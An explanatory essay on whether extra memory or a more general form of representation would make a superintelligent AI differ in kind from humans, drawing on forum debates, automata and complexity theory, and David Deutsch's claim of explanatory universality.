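# Would more memory or a more general form of representation make an intelligence different in kind?

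## What would make a gain in intelligence one of kind rather than degree?

Intelligence can improve in two ways. A *quantitative gain* makes a system faster, more accurate or able to handle larger cases of problems it could already solve, as when a clerk learns to add up accounts twice as fast. A *qualitative gain* adds new problems to the system's *reach*, which is the set of problems it can solve within stated limits on its time, memory and outside aids, such as paper or computers. A child who learns to read makes a qualitative gain, because before that she could not have learned the story from the page, however long she looked at it.

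The distinction matters in arguments about *superintelligence*, the usual name for an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. Chimpanzees have never built a rocket, and hardly anyone expects they would even after another million years with the same brains. Would a superintelligence differ from humans as humans differ from chimpanzees, or would it only do what humans do, but faster?

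In *are human brains universal*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, DragonGod argued that a more intelligent AI would only be faster than humans. Powered flight, rockets and reliable long-distance communication are useful things that a chimpanzee civilisation could not achieve at all. DragonGod could think of nothing useful that human civilisation would be similarly unable to achieve, even given the expected lifetime of the universe. An AI might have a very large advantage in efficiency, finishing in a reasonable time what would take human scientists centuries.

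Others see no reason for the ladder to stop at humans. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an essay on machine intelligence, treats the human level as an accident of slow neurons and of skulls that have to fit through a birth canal. *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (2026), a speculative theoretical paper, holds that superintelligence would require a reorganisation of thought comparable to the one that separates humans from other primates, which faster verbal reasoning would not provide. One of DragonGod's readers asked which part of the argument a chimpanzee living shortly before humans appeared could not have made by comparing itself with an ant. That is a fair objection to relying on anyone's failure to think of examples. DragonGod replied that people can describe plenty of problems they cannot solve, so problems beyond human ability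 should at least be describable.

### Memory and representation

*Working memory* is the small store of items that a mind can hold and manipulate at once. *Long-term memory* is the much larger store of what it has learned and can recall later. *Chunking* means treating several items as one unit, so that they take up one place in working memory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as a commenter notes on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. The eight digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 0, 1 would exceed that limit if held separately, but they fit easily as two years, 1945 and 2001.

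A *representation* is the form in which a mind or machine holds information. MCMXLV and 1945 represent the same number, but long multiplication is easy only with 1945. An *abstraction* keeps what many cases share and drops the rest, as the idea of a triangle does for particular triangles. DragonGod's most important concession is that a larger working memory might let an AI learn abstractions too large to fit in a human brain, but DragonGod answers in *why do people think humans are stupid* that humans can get around this limit with pen and paper or a laptop.

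### Three meanings of "qualitative"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "qualitative" itself, which people use in at least three senses.

By the strictest standard, which can be called the possibility test, one system differs in kind from another if it solves problems that the other could not solve even with unlimited time and memory. DragonGod's model for this was the difference between a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes on an endless tape, and a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Checking that a row of opening brackets is followed by an equal row of closing brackets requires keeping count. An automaton with ten states fails when the row is too long for ten states to record, and extra time does not help. A Turing machine can handle a row of any length because it keeps the count on its tape. But an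 automaton that can move along an unlimited tape and write on it is a Turing machine, so whether the two differ in kind depends on whether the tape counts as part of the system, and the same question arises for a person with a notebook.

The possibility test works less well for brains. *Computational universality* is the ability to run any program, given enough time and memory, and even simple systems can have it. DragonGod granted that even an ant's brain probably does, and placed the human difference in the learning software that runs on the neural hardware. One reader thought chimpanzees were about as universal as humans, and attributed their failure at mathematics to short lives, limited working memory and how little money anyone would spend on teaching them. Another objected that nothing finite is a universal computer, because some programs are too big for it. Either way, the strict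 test puts ants and humans in the same class, so it doesn't capture the difference that started the argument, between having rockets and not having them. Distinguishing humans by universality requires a stronger kind, such as the ability to create any explanation that anyone could create, which the physicist David Deutsch claims humans have.

In a looser sense, a gain is qualitative if the time needed to solve a problem now grows far more slowly as the problem gets bigger. For example, finding duplicates in a list of *n* entries by comparing every entry with every other takes about *n*²/2 steps. Sorting the list first and then reading through it takes on the order of *n* log *n*. At a billion steps a second, both methods take less than a thousandth of a second on a thousand entries. On a billion entries, comparing all the pairs takes about sixteen years, and sorting first takes about half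 a minute. Sorting passes this test but fails the possibility test, since comparing all the pairs would also have found the duplicates eventually.

Raw speed, by contrast, helps little when the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each added item. If a machine has to try every setting of a row of on-off switches, making it a thousand times faster lets it handle only about ten more switches in the same time. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* made a similar distinction, arguing that steady gains in speed shorten every task gradually, while steady gains in quality can suddenly shorten particular tasks. The commenter's example was an algorithm that finds approximate answers. Once its guaranteed error falls below 15 per cent, every task that requires an answer within 15 per cent of the best suddenly takes little time.

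Adding working memory can also require disproportionately more work. If a mind compares each item in working memory with every item there, going from five items to nine raises the number of comparisons from 25 to 81. If it tries the items in every possible order, the number of orderings rises from 120 to 362,880. Another commenter suspected that this is why human working memory is so small, but that is a guess with no measurement behind it.

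In the third sense, the opening test, a gain is one of kind if it opens many domains at once and makes further gains possible. One of DragonGod's readers gave the example of the first amphibian with primitive lungs, which could crawl up a beach to catch insects or eat eggs. It must have been bad at living on land, but later air-breathing animals became immensely better at it. The reader thought humans are in the amphibian's position. People 20,000 years ago, or at least 3,000 years ago, had essentially the same mental capacities as people today, and they built civilisations almost as soon, on an evolutionary timescale, as any hominid could. Present human intelligence is therefore probably near the minimum needed to build a civilisation. This is a decent reason to expect room for improvement above humans, but the analogy does not settle whether that improvement would open anything comparable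 to dry land.

A gain can pass the possibility test and still add very little to what a system can do. If the bracket-checking automaton gets one counter with no upper limit, it can check rows of any length, which no finite automaton can do, but it still cannot run arbitrary programs.

The human case seems to pass the opening test, and not merely because humans are somewhat cleverer than their relatives. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion by a self-described non-expert, finds no general pattern of smarter animals controlling their surroundings. Leopards and lions, for example, kill chimpanzees fairly often. But the opening test is hard to apply in advance. Another of DragonGod's readers asked what feature of early human language would have marked it as a qualitative advance before anyone had seen humans use it to take over the world.

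For any real system, the question has to include limits on time and outside aids. A problem that would take longer than the universe will last is out of reach, even if the possibility test counts it as solvable. Humans with no restriction on their tools could match any AI by building that AI first, so DragonGod considered only what humans could do without developing human-level AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a much more definite bar. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. These numbers are arbitrary, but they make the comparison specific enough that someone could in principle check it.

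### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom divided superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. Pablo's wiki entry *Speed superintelligence* describes the first as able to do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It improves by adding members or organising them better, and it does best on work that can be split into parts. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines the quality form as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", which leaves "qualitatively" unexplained. *Superintelligence 5* more helpfully defines it as one that carries out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do *in practice*. This wording suggests that the tasks would take humans too much time or other resources, and doesn't require them to be impossible in principle.

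Bostrom's account fits this reading. He distinguishes *direct reach*, the tasks each form is good at as it stands, from *indirect reach*, which includes whatever it could do by first creating the other forms. The three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually lead to the others.

The reading group raised the possibility that a quality superintelligence is only a radically faster human, since a human with a pencil can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, very slowly. Some commenters replied that people make too many mistakes to do this for long, and others that careful checking could correct the mistakes. A stronger reply was that following a procedure is different from finding one. A monkey with an extremely fast computer may know that it wants bananas, but it would have no idea what to program. Someone could try every program in turn,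 provided they could recognise a success, but the number of candidates doubles with each added bit of program length. Two intelligences could therefore differ in quality because one is better at finding the right procedure, even if both are computationally universal.

### If intelligence has no single scale

A jump in intelligence seems to require a scale to jump along. Kelly (2017) complained that technical people picture intelligence like loudness in decibels, on a single line from a small animal to a genius and beyond. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a philosophical argument against this picture in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A being can be very good at achieving some goals in some environments and hopeless elsewhere. There are enormously many possible goals and environments,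 and there is no privileged way to list or weight them. Any overall score therefore depends on somebody's choice of weights, and an equally plausible choice might give the same system a very different score.

Humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, sometimes within the same domain. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is also mixed. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) reports that chimpanzees beat humans at some video games with complex mazes and have better working memory, though researchers dispute the memory claim.

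One candidate for a single scale is the Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose formal grounding. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The weight of a task is 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so a task that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reasonably call this one more choice of weights. The score is also a poor test for a difference in kind, because a system could learn a whole family of complicated tasks and barely raise its average. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may be strong at some tasks and weak at others.

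So the objection succeeds against the single ladder of intelligence. It is much weaker against the three tests, which compare sets of problems and rates of growth without needing an overall score. If a system keeps all its abilities and becomes able to solve a family of problems that it could not solve before, it has made a qualitative gain on that family, however we weigh its other abilities. But we can no longer expect a single answer to whether AI stands to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, since each side may solve problems that the other cannot. The comparison has to be made domain by domain, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) still allows.

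Computability theory also gives a reason why any claim of generality must specify a family of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that no algorithm can solve every problem. The standard example is the halting problem: no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. What a claim of generality means therefore depends on the family of tasks chosen. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise treat generality as relative to the goals and environments of interest, and as a matter of degree, with no sharp break between narrow and general.

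DragonGod believes in a sharp break. In this view, a mind either is a universal learner or is not, and no kind of mind is higher. One reader asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner, and why ten points fewer should fall short when ten points more would only save time. A commenter on *are human brains universal* gave the partial answer that a broken laptop does not show that computers in general lack universality. That may explain why some people fail to learn quantum physics, but it does not establish where the threshold lies.

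## What does extra memory add to what a machine can compute?

Computer science has exact answers about what memory adds to abstract machines. The usual hierarchy runs from the finite automaton through the pushdown automaton and the linear bounded automaton to the Turing machine. Each machine can do everything the machines below it can do, and at least one thing they cannot. The linguist Noam Chomsky described a matching hierarchy of grammars in the 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to nervous systems and language models.

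### From fixed states to a stack

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between states according to a fixed table. It can tell whether a row of digits contains an even number of 1s, which takes two states, or whether a text contains a particular word.

A fixed number of states is not enough to recognize balanced brackets. An automaton with ten states, for example, must reach the same state after at least two of the eleven rows that contain from zero to ten opening brackets. Suppose these are the rows of four and seven. The automaton will then respond in the same way to whatever follows either row, so if it correctly accepts four closing brackets after the row of four, it will wrongly accept four after the row of seven. Letting the automaton move back and forth over its input does not help if it cannot write anything down, because an ordinary finite automaton with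 more states can do the same work in one pass.

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a *stack*, an unlimited memory that the machine can use only from the top. It can add a symbol or remove the top one, but it cannot read the symbols underneath. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) describes how such a machine checks nested brackets of several kinds, such as round and square ones. The machine puts each opening bracket on the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top symbol and checks that the two are of the same kind. The string is correct if every pair matches and the stack is empty at the end. This works at any depth because the bracket that opened last must close first, and that bracket is on top of the stack.

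### What an eleventh bit is worth

If the brackets never nest beyond a certain depth, the stack has a maximum size, so a finite automaton can keep track of them. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes an automaton with one state for each possible list of unclosed brackets. We can count these lists to work out exactly what a little more memory adds.

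A memory of 10 bits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. One of them has to mean that the string already has an unmatched closing bracket, which leaves 1,023. With one kind of bracket, the machine only has to track the number of unclosed brackets, so 1,023 states cover every depth from 0 to 1,022.

With two kinds of bracket, the automaton also has to keep track of the order of the open brackets. There is one empty list, two lists of one bracket, four lists of two, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 lists up to depth 9 and uses up all the states. The same 10 bits that reach depth 1,022 with one kind of bracket therefore reach only depth 9 with two. No other design can do better, because any two different lists require different closing brackets and so cannot share a state.

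An eleventh bit gives 2,048 states, which raises the depth from 1,022 to 2,046 with one kind of bracket and from 9 to 10 with two kinds.

| Bits | States | Depth with one kind | Depth with two kinds | Depth with four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,022 | 9 | 4 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 2,046 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4,094 | 11 | 5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,574 | 19 | 9 |

With four kinds, each further level of depth requires two more bits, so the twelfth bit adds no depth. The value of extra memory depends on how quickly the number of situations the machine must tell apart grows with the size of the problem. If it grows slowly, one more bit lets the machine handle much larger problems, but the bit helps very little if the number doubles or quadruples with every step.

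How a system uses its memory can matter far more than how much it has. Hewitt and colleagues studied recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word and carry a fixed number of numerical units from each word to the next. They considered 100,000 kinds of bracket, about the size of a large vocabulary, nested up to three deep. A network with a separate unit for every state would need about 10²⁰ units. A network that uses its units as a stack, with a group for each unclosed bracket, needs only 150. Hewitt and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

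Speakers rarely put clauses inside the middle of other clauses more than three levels deep, so human language requires only about three levels. An unlimited stack puts the pushdown automaton in a higher class, but processing ordinary sentences would hardly ever require the extra depth.

### The amount of memory and access to it

A pushdown automaton can check whether a word and a dividing mark are followed by the same word spelled backwards, but it cannot do this when the second copy is spelled forwards. The letter it needs first is then at the bottom of the stack, and the machine can reach it only by discarding everything above it. The stack has room for the whole word, so the machine fails only because it cannot retrieve the letters in the order it needs them.

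Two changes to the single-stack machine show how much its power depends on how it can access its memory. The first replaces the stack with a queue, where symbols enter at one end and leave at the other. The machine can now reach any symbol by moving symbols from the front to the back until it gets to the one it needs, which makes it as powerful as a Turing machine. The second change adds another stack. One stack then holds everything to the left of a position on a Turing machine's tape and the other holds everything to the right, so moving a symbol between them has the same effect as moving along the tape. Neither change adds capacity, since the single stack was already unlimited.

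A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine whose head cannot leave the stretch of tape that holds the input. It has less memory than a pushdown automaton, whose stack is unlimited, but it can read and write anywhere on that stretch, while a pushdown automaton can reach only the top of its stack. This lets it compare two copies of a word, which a pushdown automaton cannot do in general. It crosses off the first letter of one copy, crosses off the matching letter of the other, and goes back for the next.

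Above this level, easier access to memory saves time but doesn't let a machine solve new problems. The computer scientist Ryan Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, notes that a machine can solve the same problems within a given number of bits whether it moves along a tape or jumps straight to any item.

A Turing machine can always find out whether a given linear bounded automaton answers yes to a given input, because it has spare tape on which to count the automaton's steps. Suppose the automaton is deterministic, so each situation allows only one next step. With ten states, two tape symbols and an input of twenty squares, there are 10 × 20 × 2²⁰ combinations of state, head position and tape contents, or about 210 million. If the automaton is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a combination and will loop forever, so it will never answer yes.

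A Turing machine can perform a task that no deterministic linear bounded automaton can: accept the description of every such automaton that does not accept its own description, and reject the rest. The Turing machine runs each automaton on that automaton's description, counts the steps to detect endless loops, and reverses the result. A deterministic linear bounded automaton that performed this task would have to accept its own description exactly when it does not accept it, which is impossible.

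The step count is not available for Turing machines, because their tape has no end. They are also limited, because no Turing machine can solve the halting problem.

### The space hierarchy theorem

The same self-contradiction works for other amounts of memory, and it leads to the *space hierarchy theorem*, which Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis published in 1965. "Space" is the technical word for memory. Let *s*(*n*) be the amount of memory that a machine may use on an input of length *n*, and let *s*′(*n*) be a smaller allowance. If the ratio *s*′(*n*)/*s*(*n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, then a machine can solve some problems with *s*(*n*) that no machine can solve with *s*′(*n*). (A machine must be able to measure out the allowance *s*(*n*), but all the usual functions meet this condition.) Machines can therefore solve more problems with memory that grows as *n*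 log *n* than with memory that grows as *n*, and more again with *n*². However large the allowance, some larger one lets machines solve new problems.

Doubling the number of tape squares a machine may use does not expand the range of problems machines can solve, because a machine with a larger set of symbols can fit the contents of two squares into one.

This is a qualitative gain by the possibility test, since unlimited time does not make up for the missing memory. But the theorem is about how memory grows with the length of the input, so it offers little guidance to someone deciding whether to buy another gigabyte for a particular computer. The new problems also may not be useful, since the proof constructs a problem solely so that machines with less memory cannot solve it.

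Williams gives a less contrived example. The input is a program, some data and a number *k*, and the question is whether the program halts on the data without using more than *k* squares of memory. This is as hard as any problem that a machine can solve with memory proportional to its input, but it is still a question about computers. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1972 that a more natural problem, deciding whether two text patterns match exactly the same strings, can also need a great deal of memory. If the patterns can include a sign for "this part twice", the memory needed grows exponentially with their length. Twenty such signs, nested, turn a single letter into a string of about a million letters.

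At the other extreme, telling whether a row contains an even number of 1s takes one bit of memory, and adding more doesn't help. The theorem guarantees that some problems benefit from more memory, but not that a scientist or an engineer would want to solve any of them.

### Trading time for memory

A machine can often use less memory if it has more time. To find duplicates in a list, it can compare every pair of items, which is slow but requires keeping track of only two positions at once. Sorting a copy of the list first is faster, but the copy takes as much memory as the list.

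Any program that runs for *t* steps needs at most about *t* squares of memory, because each step can reach only a few new ones. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) recounts attempts to lower this limit. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant found a way to convert any program into one that uses slightly less memory, about *t*/log *t*. Paul and two other researchers then proved that no universal method could do much better, assuming that different pieces of data cannot occupy the same place in memory at the same time. The assumption seemed obvious, and progress stopped for fifty years.

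Williams reduced the number of squares needed for a run of *t* steps to about √(*t* log *t*). Ignoring constant factors, a run of a trillion steps needs about 25 billion squares with the 1975 method and about 6 million with Williams's.

His method cuts the run into blocks of *b* steps. The machine can reach only a short stretch of each tape in that time, so the result of a block depends only on what a few earlier blocks left there. Tracing these dependencies back to the input gives a tree with the final block at its root and up to *t*/*b* levels. The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps a partial result of about *b* symbols at every level. This takes *b* × *t*/*b* = *t* squares in all, so it saves no memory.

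In 2023, however, James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to evaluate such trees with much less memory, which disproved the old assumption that each piece of data needs its own place in memory. Their algorithm reuses one working area of about *b* symbols at every level and needs only about log *b* more symbols per level. The total becomes roughly *b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*. Lengthening the blocks increases the first term and decreases the second, and the two balance when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*).

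The algorithm is extremely slow. At each point of the tree, it takes on the order of 2^*b* steps, and for the trillion-step run, 2^*b* is a number with nearly two million digits. Quanta Magazine describes the method as unlikely to have practical uses. Small memories can do far more than computer scientists had believed if time is unlimited, but this method can't make up for a shortage of memory in practice.

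How a machine reaches its memory also affects this result. Williams's proof relies on the machine having to move along its tape, which keeps each block of steps within a small area. With two-dimensional tapes, the memory required rises to about (*t* log *t*)^(2/3), and with three-dimensional tapes, to about (*t* log *t*)^(3/4). For computers that can jump to any memory location, Williams proves a comparable saving only when a simple calculation can predict which locations the program will use at each step.

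The result also implies that some problems solvable with memory *n* take nearly *n*² steps or more. If *n*^1.9 steps were enough for every such problem, Williams's method could solve them all with memory of only about *n*^0.95, which the space hierarchy theorem rules out. The same argument works for any exponent below 2.

Most researchers suspect that the true gap is much wider, and that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory take longer than any fixed power of *n*, because a machine can reuse memory but not time. Whether they are right is the open question known as P versus PSPACE. The linear bounded automaton in the earlier example had only twenty squares but about 210 million combinations to run through, and each extra square would roughly double that number.

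### Why universality is a low threshold

A *universal* Turing machine reads a description of another Turing machine from its tape and carries out that machine's steps. One fixed machine can therefore compute anything that any other Turing machine can. This puts the Turing machine at the top of the usual hierarchy of machine models.

In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proposed exact definitions of what a person can calculate by following rules. Turing used his machines, while Church used recursive functions and a system of repeated substitution called the lambda calculus. Although the definitions look very different, they pick out the same functions. Every later attempt at a definition has picked out those functions too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023). The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing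 machine can carry out any method that a person could follow by rote with pencil and paper.

A very simple system can reach this level. Rule 110 governs a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change at once. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule is universal, meaning that a suitable starting pattern can make the row carry out any computation. However, the pattern has to continue for ever in both directions, so the system as a whole is less simple than its rule.

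Other designs have only one instruction. A common version subtracts the number in one memory location from the number in another, and jumps to a chosen place in the program if the result is zero or less. To add *x* to *y*, the program subtracts *x* from zero and then subtracts the result from *y*. With unlimited memory, programs using only this instruction can compute anything that a Turing machine can. The hundreds of instructions in a modern processor make it much faster, but they don't let it compute anything that the single instruction couldn't compute given enough time.

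In theory, there is a higher threshold. An *accelerating* Turing machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its next, then a quarter, and so on, so it can complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by writing 0 in an answer square, running the program in question, and changing the 0 to 1 if the program halts. After two seconds, the square would hold the right answer.

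Such a machine has to speed up without limit, and nobody has one. István Németi and his colleagues have proposed a computer that would instead use the way gravity slows time. They argue that it does not conflict with accepted physics and that people might build one some day. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, gave an opposing argument in 1980, proving that a Turing machine can match any device that satisfies four principles, which include a minimum size for its parts and a maximum speed for its signals. Gandy's principles do not cover continuous devices or Németi's computer.

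The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote. People often cite it as if it also showed that no physical system can compute more than a Turing machine, but that is a separate claim about physics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an open question. Quantum computers do not change this, because the debate about them is over how fast they can solve problems that ordinary computers could also solve eventually. So far, nobody has shown that any physical machine can compute something a Turing machine cannot.

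### Real computers are finite

No physical machine reaches the Turing machine's level either, because none has an endless tape. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory has about 137 billion bits. Strictly speaking, it is a finite automaton, and the number of its states has about 41 billion digits. Adding a hard disk, or every data centre on Earth, would increase the number of states without changing the class, so by this standard no physical computer differs in kind from the ten-state automaton that failed to count brackets.

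That is correct, but a laptop is much more useful because its program doesn't have to change as the brackets nest deeper. To take the two-kind bracket automaton from depth 9 to depth 10, an engineer has to add 1,024 states and fill in the table for each. A laptop can do the same job with a stack and a program of perhaps a dozen lines, and the same program works for depth 10 million. If the program runs out of memory, the owner can add more and run it again unchanged.

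A basic pocket calculator can only carry out the operations on its keys. Doubling its memory might let it handle longer numbers, but it still couldn't check brackets, sort a list or play chess, because it has no way to store and follow a program.

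## Is human thought already universal?

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that a threshold like the one between a pocket calculator and a laptop separates humans from other animals, and that there is no higher one. He calls what humans have *explanatory universality*, the ability to create any explanation that can be created. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster than people and hold more in mind at once, but it could not understand anything that people cannot.

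### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made the case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). It has five steps:

1. Some systems improve gradually and then jump to universality. Number systems are one of his examples. Roman numerals, under the usual rules, stop at 3,999 unless somebody adds new symbols, while ten digits with place value can write any whole number.
2. Brains and computers have both made this jump in computation. Either can run any program, given enough time and memory, so they differ in hardware only by speed and memory.
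3. People can make up for limits of speed and memory with aids such as pencil and paper or computers.
4. If a barrier to understanding remained that no aid could remove, part of the world would be inexplicable. Deutsch likens this to an appeal to the supernatural, as arbitrary as the myth of Persephone.
5. People can therefore understand anything that any being can understand, and a truly general AI would have the same range as a person.

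He is more tentative about the AI part of the last step. He says he is guessing that every such AI would be a person, and he assumes there are no levels in between only because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch asks what capacity human brains would be missing. He argues that computers can supply it if it is speed or memory. If no machine could supply it, he sees no difference between Rees's hidden realm and the underworld of the Greeks.

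Rees might reply that an alien brain could have special circuits for ideas that humans cannot form. In *David Deutsch*, an interview for Patel's podcast, Deutsch answers this objection with the example of someone born without the part of the brain that lets people feel love. That part exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could take its place, and the person could then feel love. Deutsch thinks the same is true of circuits for mathematical insight, or for anything an alien might understand.

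In 2025 he applied the argument to current AI in Sana's *David Deutsch*, another podcast interview. He said that the hardware of brains, chess engines and large language models is all at the same level because, in his view, nothing can compute more than a universal Turing machine. They differ in their programs, and nobody yet understands, even in principle, the program for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI capable of every kind of thinking that people do. Deutsch finds language models very useful and thinks they may have doubled his writing speed, but he considers them almost the opposite of AGI. Deutsch and Siskin also separate progress in AI from progress in AGI in the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. Deutsch doesn't expect an AGI on a fast computer to have any special advantage, since a human can use a fast computer too.

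Deutsch told Sana's interviewers that the first sign of AGI would be a theory of general intelligence, and that he would not look for that sign in a machine. But he has also accepted a test based on results, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the solution. Deutsch said this would convince him. This standard is much more usable than waiting for a theory, although almost every human would fail it.

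### From running programs to creating explanations

Computational universality does not imply explanatory universality. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gives Walker the example of the chip in his washing machine, which is a universal computer because programming a general chip is now cheaper than building special circuits, but which has never explained anything. He also says that a universal machine comes with almost no knowledge built in. Universality shows that some program for an AGI exists, because a universal machine can simulate whatever a brain does, but it does not help us find that program.

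Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could make the intricate changes needed to its neurons. Apes have less memory than people, but he thinks people use only part of theirs at any time. If he is right, ape hardware is already good enough, and people must be universal explainers because of the program their brains run, which nobody understands.

Deutsch's claim about explanation is a conjecture, and Turing's proof about computation does not carry over to it. Turing could prove that one machine can do the work of all the others because he had an exact definition of his machines and could write out the universal one in full. Nobody has an exact definition of an explanation, or a description of the program that creates explanations in people. The other jumps to universality are also each limited to a particular domain. Place-value digits cover the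 whole numbers, but people had to add something new to write fractions, and again to write the square root of −1.

Universality does carry over in one trivial sense. If explanations are finite texts, a very short program can produce all of them by printing every possible text in order of length. But with 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴²⁹ texts of 300 characters, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Deutsch means something much stronger, which is that people can find good explanations without going through all the bad ones, by guessing and criticising their guesses. Computability theory does not establish whether a mind that can do this for fire and quantum theory can do it for everything.

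Deutsch made a better argument to the psychologist Steven Pinker in the same conversation. Nobody can know in advance what kind of knowledge a problem will require. Someone in 1900 who wanted a plentiful supply of electricity had no reason to study uranium. A machine built then that could not think of uranium might have improved steam engines for a while, but it would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch expects any mind with a fixed range of ideas to eventually stop making progress for the same reason.

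People have not obviously hit a limit on what they can understand, even though their brains did not evolve for nuclear physics. This is good evidence that the range of human thought is very wide, but weak evidence that it has no limit. Science is only a few centuries old, and people close to a limit might notice only that progress in some field had slowed.

### Learning what another mind can learn

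DragonGod has a more modest version of universality, in which a mind is universal if it can eventually learn any real-world subject that another agent can learn, excluding skills that would be of no use to that mind. DragonGod admits that this is only a rough indication of the idea.

A reader objected that very few people can understand the work of the mathematician Terence Tao. Another reader, who shared DragonGod's view, asked whether you would really fail to understand one of Tao's theorems if that were your only purpose in life, someone provided for all your needs, and experts were always there to answer questions. This reader thought that nearly everyone in the discussion could learn any idea that Tao understands, though it would take them longer.

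That seems plausible for the people in that discussion, but the experts in this story already know the theorem. The story suggests that humans could follow a superintelligence's discoveries if it were willing to teach them, but it doesn't show that humans would ever have made those discoveries themselves, which Deutsch's universality requires.

DragonGod saw a possible exception in an AI that could follow many lines of thought at once within a single mind. Such an AI might be able to work with abstractions that a mind with one line of thought could not handle in any reasonable time. DragonGod considered this the closest thing to a difference in kind that anyone had proposed.

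### A planner that can use any idea

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay on the difficulty of making AI safe, Thane Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is binary, so a system either has it or does not. In the comments, Ruthenis explains this threshold by dividing general intelligence into two parts. One is a computationally universal way of building ideas, which can represent any mathematical structure. The other is a planner that can use any idea the mind builds without practising with it first.

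Suppose you lose all memory of tic-tac-toe. Someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects you to win easily. You might play some games in your head, but you would soon see from the rules that the centre is a good square, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of a side on two. You wouldn't start with random moves and slowly learn which ones work. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to eat it to learn whether it is good.

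Ruthenis also argues that any capable agent needs this ability. The world is too big for any mind to represent in full detail, so a mind has to work with summaries, and these follow rules of their own. A ball does not behave like the particles it is made of, and a writer cannot learn how to construct a plot from grammar alone. A mind that could not handle a new kind of object would be stuck whenever it met one, much as Deutsch's machine is stuck without uranium.

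Minds that have the planner can still differ a great deal in how much working memory they give it, how often they use it, and how much they let instinct override it. A system that had only just crossed the threshold might therefore behave almost exactly like one that had not. Ruthenis accepts that outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two apart, which makes the theory hard to test.

One commenter agreed that computation has a threshold but thought it was far too low to matter. General-purpose computers passed it decades ago, and programmers have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings, gives more weight to simple ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. It can plan with any abstraction. No computer can run AIXI in full, and as far as the commenter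 knew, switching to cut-down versions had never improved results nearly as much as other changes.

The commenter thought humans differ from other animals because of accumulated content. Many animals remember, pursue goals and try out new strategies, but language and culture also let humans build up concepts, techniques and instruments over many generations.

Ruthenis replied that culture depends on the planner, since hearing an idea doesn't help a mind that cannot use it. The planner in turn needs a large stock of knowledge, which would explain why simple programs gain nothing from having one. The commenter saw no reason to add a hidden binary property when language and culture already explain the gap. But another reader asked why more species have not developed cultures like those of early hominids, and suspected that humans began with some small extra ability that let genes and culture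 reinforce each other. Another suggestion was that human hands were unusually good for using tools.

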